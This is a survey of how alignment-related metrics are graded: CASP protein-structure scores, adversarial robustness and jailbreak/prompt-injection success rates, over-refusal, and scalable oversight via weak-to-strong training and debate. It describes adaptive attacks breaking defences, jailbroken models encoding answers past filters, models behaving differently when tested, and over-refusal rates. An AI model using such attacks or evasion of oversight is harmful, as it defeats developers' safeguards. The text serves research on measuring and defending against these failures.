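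Researchers could also check the experimental structures that served as the answer key. Those structures are interpretations of raw measurements, so researchers can test whether a prediction fits the measurements better. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* reports this comparison for three CASP14 targets that laboratories had studied by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). For two of them, AlphaFold 2's model fitted the data as well as or better than the laboratory's structure, and one model helped to produce a corrected structure. The laboratory's structure fitted better for the third protein, which moves a lot. Three proteins is a small sample, but the check is strong because the GDT_TS score did not use the raw data.

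### Complexes, ligands and RNA

Later rounds posed harder problems, such as predicting the structure of complexes, in which several protein chains fit together. Many proteins work in this form. Predictions of complexes improved enormously in 2022, but progress then slowed. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) write in their overview of the 2024 round, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, that "things seem to have stalled".

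Scores for single proteins barely moved between 2022 and 2024, even though DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3, probably because there is little left to gain. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think most predictions now agree with experiment about as closely as experimental error allows. Large proteins are the main exception. Of the 21 cases in which even the best model scored below 90, 18 came from proteins of 500 amino acids or more.

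The other categories still had much room for improvement. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes with high accuracy. Antibodies bound to their targets were especially difficult to predict, probably because the two molecules did not evolve together and so lack the correlated mutations that help in predicting other complexes.

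For ligands, the small molecules that bind to proteins and include most drugs, AlphaFold 3 had a median error of just over 1 ångström. A chemist choosing the next compound to make would want about that accuracy, so roughly half of its predictions were good enough. The test was fairly easy because the proteins were well-known drug targets. Predictions of how strongly each ligand binds were much worse. Their rank correlation with experiment was 0.42, where 1 is a perfect ranking, and it did not improve when the organisers gave entrants the true structures.

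Predictions were worst for RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA. Nearly all were poor when there was no related structure to copy from, and deep learning did no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute this mainly to a shortage of training data. The Protein Data Bank added only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024.

CASP17, the 2026 round, concentrated on these weak points. CASP told laboratories that, as a rule of thumb, a structure AlphaFold 3 could already predict well was probably not worth submitting. This change keeps the contest informative, but a lower average score in 2026 would not show that methods had got worse. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, write that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Centre in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins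 and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best of their candidate structures. These rankings do not measure how far the field has closed its gap with experiment.

### What the score left out

A single correct structure does not fully describe many proteins. Some proteins have disordered regions, which have no stable shape until they bind to something. Others switch between two folds in response to signals in the cell. *Fold-switching proteins*, a 2025 review, cites an estimate that up to 4 percent of the proteins in the Protein Data Bank do this.

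CASP has tried to grade predictions for molecules that take more than one shape. In 2024 the assessors counted five of ten such targets as partial successes, and anybody's prediction of a shape that was not already known was accurate for only one of them. The grading is also less reliable. For one piece of HIV's RNA, experimenters had observed two shapes, and the closest prediction lay between them. That prediction may have been wrong, or it may have been a real shape that no experiment had captured.

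The path a chain takes as it folds is even harder to grade. Experimenters have determined very few structures of half-folded proteins, as *Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics* (2026) points out, so there is no answer key like the one for finished structures. But for some proteins, they know whether folding happens in one step or passes through intermediate stages. Outeiral and colleagues used this knowledge to test whether good structure predictors had learned anything about folding.

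"Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding" reports a test of whether prediction programs capture how proteins fold. Seven programs were modified to record each structure they passed through on the way to an answer, and these records were used to distinguish 90 proteins that fold in one step from 80 that don't. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, the best program scored 0.675, while a formula that used only chain length scored 0.739. AlphaFold 2's intermediate structures, which DeepMind supplied, appeared to do about as well as those of the best program. EVfold was the least accurate of the programs at predicting structures, but its records were the second best at predicting folding in the larger of the paper's two tests.

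This shows that a high score for the final structure is poor evidence that a program contains information about how the protein folds. It is not a flaw in the programs, because nobody built them to imitate folding and their intermediate structures are only steps in a calculation.

### Was the protein folding problem solved?

John Moult, who co-founded CASP and chairs it, said at the end of the 2020 conference that the structure prediction problem for single protein chains was solved. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)* (2021), the organisers' account of that round, went a little further, calling the results a solution to "the classical protein-folding problem, at least for single proteins". *Solution of the protein structure prediction problem at last* (Agard, Bowman and colleagues, 2022) also described the prediction problem as solved and treated disordered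 proteins as a new frontier.

Chen and colleagues define the problem differently. They accept that AI can predict structures, and that this may be enough for a project that needs only a structure. But they compare it to skipping to the last scene of a film, where the viewer learns how the story ends but not why. AlphaFold 2 learned its patterns from proteins that had already folded, so it never has to account for the physics of folding. They want a theory that derives the structure from physics and chemistry, and they expect the learned patterns to help, as Kepler's laws of planetary motion helped Newton.

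Critics also dispute AlphaFold 2's accuracy. In *The protein folding problem is solved. But the debate continues*, the crystallographer John Helliwell discusses their view that even its best predictions are only about as accurate as a blurry experimental structure, at a resolution of around 4 ångströms. He tested this on an enzyme he had studied for his doctorate in the 1970s, adjusting AlphaFold's model of the human version to fit X-ray data from the sheep version at 2 ångströms. The final fit was typical of a structure at that resolution. He reckons the model would have saved him about a year. This is a single protein, and the adjustment will have removed some of the model's errors, so the test shows that the prediction was an excellent starting point, but not that it was accurate to 2 ångströms.

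Most of the disagreement disappears once the parts of the problem are kept separate. For most single proteins, researchers can predict the structure a sequence folds into well enough to call that part solved. How and why proteins fold into those structures remain open questions, and CASP gave no credit for work on them. This may have affected the field. Outeiral and colleagues note that early entrants took ideas from the physics of folding, but methods based on known structures soon overtook them. But *Determinants of Protein Folding Pathways* (2026) reports that attention is now moving to how proteins fold, because prediction is largely solved. The best CASP entries for RNA and for antibodies in 2024 also combined physics with deep learning.

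### Why the score kept its meaning

It is very hard to raise a GDT_TS score without predicting the structure better, unlike a BLEU score, which a translation system could raise without translating better. A model that scores close to 100 has its backbone in nearly the right place, because GDT_TS measures the backbone's position. Developers could therefore optimise for it as hard as they liked. By the five questions for judging a score, it is a credible metric for the structure of single proteins.

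CASP needed a score that closely matched its target, but it also needed to keep entrants from obtaining the answers. It kept the answers secret and used new proteins in each round, so memorising old ones was of limited use. Entrants also could not change the answers, because a protein folds the same way whatever anyone predicts about it.

An alignment metric needs ground truth that the model can't look up. People can create this ground truth themselves instead of finding it in nature, for example by planting an error in a program before asking a model to find it. There can be more than one right answer, as long as the grader can recognise every correct one, as a proof checker does. If people are going to optimise hard for the score, a high score must also be very difficult to get without the property they care about.

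The hardest condition to meet is that measuring something should not change it. A protein's structure is the same whether or not it is used in a contest, but a language model may recognise a test and behave differently, even if the questions are kept secret.

Even a metric that meets all these conditions may not lead to quick progress. CASP also scores predicted RNA structures against experimental ones, but there are few examples to learn from. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) shows a related difficulty. It asked coding agents to predict CASP16 structures without specialised neural networks. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it could not. The agents had no access to the true structures while they worked, and standard physics-based energy scores were barely better than chance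 at picking the better of two attempts.

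## Robustness to adversarial inputs

An AI system is robust if it keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses inputs to make it misbehave, for instance by disguising a dangerous request as part of a story. Research on robustness therefore has to deal with an opponent, unlike research on protein structure prediction.

Adversarial robustness looks like the easiest area of alignment to grade because people can observe failures, such as a classifier labeling a cat as a dog or a chatbot giving instructions it should have refused to give. Researchers can attack their own copy of a system as often as they like without harming anyone, and a program can run most of the attacks. Grading is still difficult because the system also has to withstand attacks that nobody has tried yet. Researchers first ran into this problem with image classifiers.

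### Robust accuracy

Changes too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel a photograph. Researchers call an input designed to cause such a mistake an adversarial example. To find one, an attacker with a copy of the network computes its gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the network's error. The attacker then adjusts the pixels to increase the error, and repeats both steps many times.

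*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images that a network labels correctly under every allowed change. A common rule allows the attacker to shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Nobody can check every such change to an image, so researchers run an attack and count the images that are still labelled correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on more images, and a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is.

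In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. Adversarial examples still existed, but the usual gradient-based search could not find them. Some defences first cleaned up the image with a step that had no usable gradient. The cleaned image looked much like the original, so the researchers could ignore that step when computing the gradient. With adjustments like this, they defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially, and reduced the accuracy of four to zero.

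An adaptive attack is one that someone has redesigned to beat a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences whose developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. If so, no fixed procedure can fully grade a new defence. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) offers a partial answer, a tool that assembles an attack to suit each defence. The tool clearly beat the best standard test on 10 of 24 defences and did at least about as well on the rest, but it built its attacks from techniques that people had already invented.

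### Standard attacks and certificates

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests every network with the same set of four attacks, called AutoAttack. Each attack runs only on the images where the previous ones failed. The leaderboard excludes networks with zero gradients, random behaviour or an internal optimisation loop, since these features often defeat standard attacks without making a network more robust. It also accepts results from outside attacks and shows the lowest accuracy anyone has found. An additional attack on the top network in 2021 found very little that AutoAttack had missed, lowering robust accuracy only from 66.58 to 66.56 percent.

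That network was tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best robust accuracy on this test has since risen to 75.28 percent. The network that achieved this labels 93.6 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary network. Robustness papers rarely report this gap. Across the 98 networks on the test's leaderboard, accuracy on unaltered photographs averaged 7.6 points below that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar design.

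A certificate provides a lower bound on robust accuracy, by proving that no allowed change can alter the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe a way to do this for a classifier of any design. They add random noise to an image many times, with standard deviation *σ*, and take the label that the classifier gives most often. Suppose it gives this label with probability at least *p*ᴀ, and any other label with probability at most *p*ʙ. The most common label then stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

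*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*ᴀ) − Φ⁻¹(*p*ʙ)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. If *σ* is 0.5, *p*ᴀ is 0.9 and *p*ʙ is 0.1, the radius *R* is about 0.64. The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, which cannot overturn a large majority.

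The certificate guarantees that no attack within the radius will change the label, including attacks nobody has invented, though the label may be wrong to begin with. There is also a small chance that the certificate is false, because the probabilities have to be estimated from samples, but the user can make this chance as low as they like.

The main limitation is that certified radii are small. Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct label for 49 percent of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, but only 12 percent at a radius of 3. A change of size 1 can alter a thousand pixel values by 8 steps each. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people cannot see.

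### Pixel changes as a proxy for security

Many papers presented this work as a contribution to security. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) looked for a real system whose attacker would need to make changes that nobody could notice, and found no compelling example. In the usual example, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign to make a self-driving car crash, but the attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Spammers and malware authors do attack real classifiers, but they write their material from scratch and don't care whether it resembles an earlier example.

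The measure also poorly reflects what people notice. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it counts as a large change because almost every pixel value is different. Gilmer and colleagues found it troubling that one metric dominated the field when later work so often disproved the reported values.

Croce and colleagues accept that resistance to small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and they note that it has uses outside security, such as making networks easier to interpret. Researchers could use the metric to find out which defences worked against small changes, but not whether a defended system was secure.

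### Attack success rate

Attacks on language models usually take one of two forms. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to make it act against its user's interests. Attackers can write whatever they like, so these attacks have no equivalent of the limit on pixel changes used in tests of image classifiers.

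The usual score is the attack success rate. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for a harmful behaviour *y* and *N* attempts *x*₁ to *x*ɴ as

ASR = (1/*N*) × Σ *c*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*),

where *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's response and the grader *c* gives 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 if not. They found at least nine different test setups in earlier papers. With the simple graders then in use, the permitted length of the response could by itself change the rate by up to 30 percent. HarmBench therefore fixes the length. It also supplies 510 harmful behaviours and a trained grader, and forbids developers to tune their methods on the 410 behaviours in its test set.

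The simplest graders look for refusal phrases and count any response without one as a successful jailbreak. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43 percent of the time, but the responses they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They also found that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable, so a response can be useless even when the model is willing to help.

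Their own grader, StrongREJECT, has a judge model decide whether the response is a refusal and rate how specific and convincing it is, with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Souly and colleagues compared graders with human ratings of 1,361 responses. A grader that searched for refusal phrases overestimated harm by 0.48 on this scale, and its ranking of 17 jailbreak methods was negatively correlated with the human ranking. StrongREJECT and the HarmBench grader were each off by about 0.01 on average.

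The measured success rate of a jailbreak can depend greatly on the grader. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured a 96.0 percent success rate for translation attacks when they graded responses with a phrase search, and 2.7 percent when they used a judge model following StrongREJECT's instructions. For one of the three models they tested, 31 of 50 responses only translated the request back into English.

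Even a well-tested judge can fail on the strange text that attacks produce. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 responses that a StrongREJECT grader had flagged as harmful and rated only 1,437 of them harmful. Four other judge models did little better than chance on a balanced sample of these responses. The sample excluded responses the first grader had rated harmless, including many easy refusals, so the judges would do better on ordinary data. But these false alarms inflate attack success rates, and they matter most for attacks that generate thousands of responses and keep the one a judge rates most harmful.

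Judges can also miss real harm. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports that adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful response reversed the verdicts of general chat models used as judges 57 to 100 percent of the time.

### Why rates are hard to compare

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a published comparison in which one attack had a success rate of 89 percent and another had a rate of 31 percent. The first attack had 392 attempts at each request, and the second had one. A request with a 1 percent chance of working on each attempt has a 98 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 independent attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also put 160 unaltered requests to an older model, Llama 2, 50 times each with highly random sampling, and 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once.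 An earlier study had reported 88 percent for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on this model, though it used a different judge.

Judges can also make different errors on different models. If *α* is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of harmful responses caught) × *α* + (share of harmless responses flagged) × (1 − *α*).

Suppose that attacks on two models both succeed 50 percent of the time, and that the judge labels 80 percent of each model's responses correctly. If the judge flags 90 percent of the first model's harmful responses and 30 percent of its harmless ones, the measured success rate is 60 percent. If it flags 76 percent of the second model's harmful responses and 16 percent of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 46 percent. The second model looks safer only because the judge makes different errors on its responses.

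The requests themselves may not be harmful either. One of the 160 asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model has little reason to refuse.

Attack success rates for a single model also vary with the setting. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1 percent.

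### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks, so it is easy to run and repeat. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that relying on such tests made the evaluation of language model defences worse than that of image defences a decade earlier. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and adapted their methods to each one. Their attacks worked more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that let through as few as 1 percent of a benchmark's static prompt injections let through more than 95 percent of the adaptive ones. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely fooled the grader. They also ran a competition with over 500 people, who succeeded in every scenario.

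The gap is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the strongest static and adaptive attacks on a range of defences. Switching from static to adaptive attacks raised the average success rate from 21.7 to 41.8 percent on one small model, and by 11.5 points on another. But adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 percent of the time against some of the defences that did best on static tests. A static score can therefore mislead developers about how strong a defence is and which one to choose.

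In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI agent revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked was ordinary program code that checked each response before the user received it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Code can do this well when what it should look for can be specified in advance. Filtering harmful advice in general is harder, and Mazeika and colleagues note that a jailbroken model can encode its answer to get past a filter.

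### Over-refusal

A chatbot that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. XSTest, for example, uses harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), one defence cut the average attack success rate on a Llama 2 model from 14.2 to 1.3 percent, but it also cut the share of XSTest questions that the model answered from 72 to 10 percent.

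Ordinary tests of usefulness can miss when a defence refuses too many harmless requests. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes two defences that refused fewer than 1 percent of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions but raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points. RPO, the defence with the larger increase, was also one of the 12 that Nasr and colleagues broke, and their attacks on it succeeded 98 percent of the time.

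A model that refuses more requests is not necessarily safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation across 21 models between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones (*r* = −0.03). One model refused 40.7 percent of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.7 percent of the harmful ones. Developers can therefore hope to lower both rates, but they have to report both to show that a defence does more than increase refusals.

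Recent models have improved on some of these tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark run by an outside company, Gray Swan. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

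### What a low attack rate shows

One verified successful attack proves that a system can fail, but a low success rate is much weaker evidence of robustness. If a model resists 3,000 attacks drawn at random from a collection, an evaluator can conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about one in a thousand attacks in that collection would work. This bound doesn't cover attacks outside the collection, which a real attacker will look for.

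By the five questions for judging a score, robust accuracy is a credible metric for resistance to small changes in images. The correct labels are independent of the network, testing is safe and takes few resources, and certificates hold under any amount of optimisation. Robust accuracy is at best a partial metric for the security of a system that uses an image classifier, because attackers can also make large changes.

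Attack success rate partly measures a language model's robustness. Testing is safe if researchers choose the requests carefully. StrongREJECT (Souly et al.) uses only questions whose answers were already easy to find, and it can run and score a dozen jailbreaks on its full set of questions for less than a dollar. A program can reliably grade some prompt injections by checking whether a secret leaked, but jailbreaks need a judge, which is less reliable.

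Automated robustness scores are least reliable when a defence has been heavily optimised to raise them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that AI agents can already improve small models' scores on jailbreak and prompt injection tests, with gains that carry over to a held-out test. But the attacks in a fixed held-out test don't adapt to the defence. To find out whether the defence is robust, someone has to attack it with knowledge of how it works, and do so again whenever it changes.

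## Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong supervision

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot reliably check. A person can usually tell whether a jailbroken chatbot's reply is harmful by reading it, but much of the work that developers want from future AI systems will be harder to judge. For example, if a model more capable than any programmer writes a million lines of complicated code, people may be unable to tell whether it is safe to run.

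Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, training rewards both. Some researchers try to help the supervisor, for instance with advice from other AI systems. Others accept that the supervisor will make mistakes and look for training methods that let a strong model do better than the labels it learns from. Testing either kind of method seems to require someone who already knows the right answers.

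### Hiding the answers from the supervisor

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way round this called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model could do better than one group of people but worse than another. In health advice, for example, a model may know more than most internet users and less than a doctor. The non-experts try to get advice as good as a doctor's from the model, without any help from doctors. Everyone would be in their position with a superhuman model, but here doctors can assess whether they succeeded.

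Cotra intended sandwiching for fuzzy tasks, with experts as the final judges. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) reported the first sandwiching experiment. It replaced the experts with an answer key, which let a computer grade the result, but the tasks were multiple-choice questions rather than fuzzy ones.

Their participants answered 100 MMLU questions with a chatbot's help and another 100 without. People alone got 57.2 percent right, and the chatbot alone got 65.6 percent with the best prompting method. People who could question the chatbot got 75.4 percent, compared with an estimated 90 percent for experts. Another group had five minutes to answer each question about a short story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The chatbot's help raised their accuracy from 48.6 to 76.8 percent.

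Each result comes from only four people, after the researchers excluded one participant per task who, without help, did better than the model. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which a real supervisor could not do. Even so, they were often too confident. Their combined vote was wrong on about a fifth of the 84 MMLU questions where it reached the maximum confidence of 99 percent.

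### Performance gap recovered

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, removed people from the experiment altogether. Working at OpenAI, they used a small language model as the supervisor and a large one as the student. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, and its score served as the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

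PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score).

If the weak supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 70 and the ceiling model 80, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A student that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. The measure becomes unreliable when the supervisor's and ceiling model's scores are close. If the ceiling were 62 percent, a one-point error in the student's score would change the PGR by 0.5.

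A large student model can outperform its supervisor because the student has already learned a great deal from its original training data. The supervisor's labels only have to indicate which task the student should do, rather than teach it the task from scratch, and even labels with many mistakes can be enough for that. The risk is that the student also learns to copy the mistakes.

Burns and colleagues found that students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but how much better depended on the task. On 22 standard language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap, but with the smallest supervisor the largest student's median PGR was only about 0.25. It rose to nearly 0.8 when training also rewarded the student for keeping its own confident predictions, even where these contradicted the supervisor's labels.

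On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were similar in size. Working in several small steps, with each model supervising a slightly larger one, improved the results. Results were worst for reward models trained to predict people's preferences, where the PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. This result is the most worrying because companies use reward models to train chatbots.

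The experiments also show how easily the hidden correct answers can leak into a method. On the language tasks, stopping training when the student did best on those answers raised the PGR by 15 percentage points. Burns and colleagues call this cheating, since a real supervisor would not have the answers. They had checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, so they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks for testing.

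Later research has looked for better ways to handle the supervisor's mistakes. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, within its own statistical framework, that training on weak labels does not produce a consistent estimator, so the student need not converge on the right answers however many labels it gets. *Trust Functions* (2026) therefore tries to learn which of the weak supervisor's labels to trust. It notes that confident but wrong labels do the most damage when the new examples differ from those the supervisor was trained on. PGR has also become a target for automated research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that AI agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on a test where two human researchers had reached 0.23.

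### Debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to improve the supervisor's judgement. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge reads the arguments and chooses an answer. Researchers hope that lying is a losing strategy because the opponent can point out the lie. Theorists have proved that some forms of debate work for idealised debaters. Researchers usually score a debate method by judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer.

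Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate on questions about science fiction stories in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The judge was the weaker party because only the debaters could read the story. Debaters could quote from it, and a program marked each quotation as genuine or not. After three rounds, the judge chose between two answers. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, while the judge asks it questions.

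| | Language model as judge | Person as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one most likely to persuade a judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This is encouraging because developers can train a model to be persuasive without knowing the right answers. But choosing the best of 16 arguments is weak optimisation compared with training a model to win.

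Debate may have helped in this experiment by passing on evidence from a story the judge couldn't see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added tasks in which the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable. They used nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, and language models judged every debate. Debate beat consultancy throughout. When the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, debate also beat the judge answering alone, but letting the judge read the text worked better still. When no text was hidden, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone, and the weakest judge did worse with it.

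In one variation, the consultant could choose which answer to defend, and judges were about as convinced when it was wrong as when it was right. Training on such verdicts would reinforce the consultant's mistakes. Judges were much better at rejecting a wrong answer when a second model argued against it.

### What judge accuracy misses

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because half the time the judge hears only the argument for the wrong answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong score. It describes a hypothetical method called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time on a sample of school mathematics questions, so OpenTrust would give very high judge accuracy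 with no oversight.

They propose measuring how much a method rewards a model for telling the truth. Let *p*ᴛ be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after a model has argued for it, and *p*ꜰ the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after the model has argued for that instead. The agent score difference is

ASD = log *p*ᴛ − log *p*ꜰ.

If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is the difference between the natural logarithms of those probabilities, about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the score is zero, as it should be. In a small trial with 100 mathematics questions, debate scored highest, and consultancy scored lower than the judge working without help. The measure depends on models that researchers told to argue for a false answer, and a model that deceives people without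 being told to might do it differently.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, to measure how well oversight works as the gap in ability between supervisor and model grows. The researchers had language models play four games in which a guard tries not to be fooled by an opponent, and estimated how skill at each game increases with general ability. They then calculated how well a chain of guards would do if each one oversaw a slightly stronger model, which then became the next guard.

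For a total gap of 400 Elo points, the chance of every step succeeding was 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for the party game Mafia, 10.0 percent for finding sabotage hidden in code and 9.4 percent for a simulated AI escape. All four chances fall as the overseen model gets stronger. The figures come from curves fitted to games between 2025 models and older ones, so the exact values matter less than how much the games differ. A good score on debate is weak evidence that the same supervisor would notice sabotaged code.

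### Judges in 2026

Recent experiments help explain why debate works in some settings and fails in others. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose solutions a computer can check. One model proposed a solution, another criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models. In these three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them.

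Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Accepting a wrong solution is a worse error than rejecting a correct one, because it rewards a model for flawed reasoning. Further rounds of argument made no difference, so a single critique would have worked as well with less compute. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues did not test whether the result extends to fuzzy tasks.

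*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has models work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify, so that less depends on how well the judge resists persuasion.

Most of these experiments use language models as judges because people are slow and expensive. Khan and colleagues used over a thousand hours of paid work to get their human results. But people and models can respond to debate differently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people and several models to judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy did not help. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent.

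Debate did not consistently help the model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain than the people did. Still, the result is a reason not to choose an oversight method for people by its effect on model judges. The human result is also modest, since guessing between two answers would give 50 percent accuracy.

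Debate depends on true claims being more persuasive than false ones, and this advantage may not last. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined conversations in which a language model tried to persuade someone of a true or false claim. When people were unsure of the answer, the model was equally persuasive either way. False claims were less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth, but supervisors need the most help with questions they are unsure about. In one experiment, the advantage of true claims was also smaller when models did the persuading than when people did, so it might shrink as persuaders improve. The people in these conversations heard only one side, so a debate opponent might restore some of the advantage.

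### How far the tests resemble the real problem

A weak model's mistakes may be unlike a person's. Large models learn from so much human writing that they are very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. A superhuman model might therefore learn to give the answer its human supervisor expects. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied their weak supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, but those students had little training in imitating small language models. This may partly explain the high PGR on some tasks. Burns and colleagues suggest checking with human supervisors who are far less capable than the model, such as eight- or nine-year-old children.

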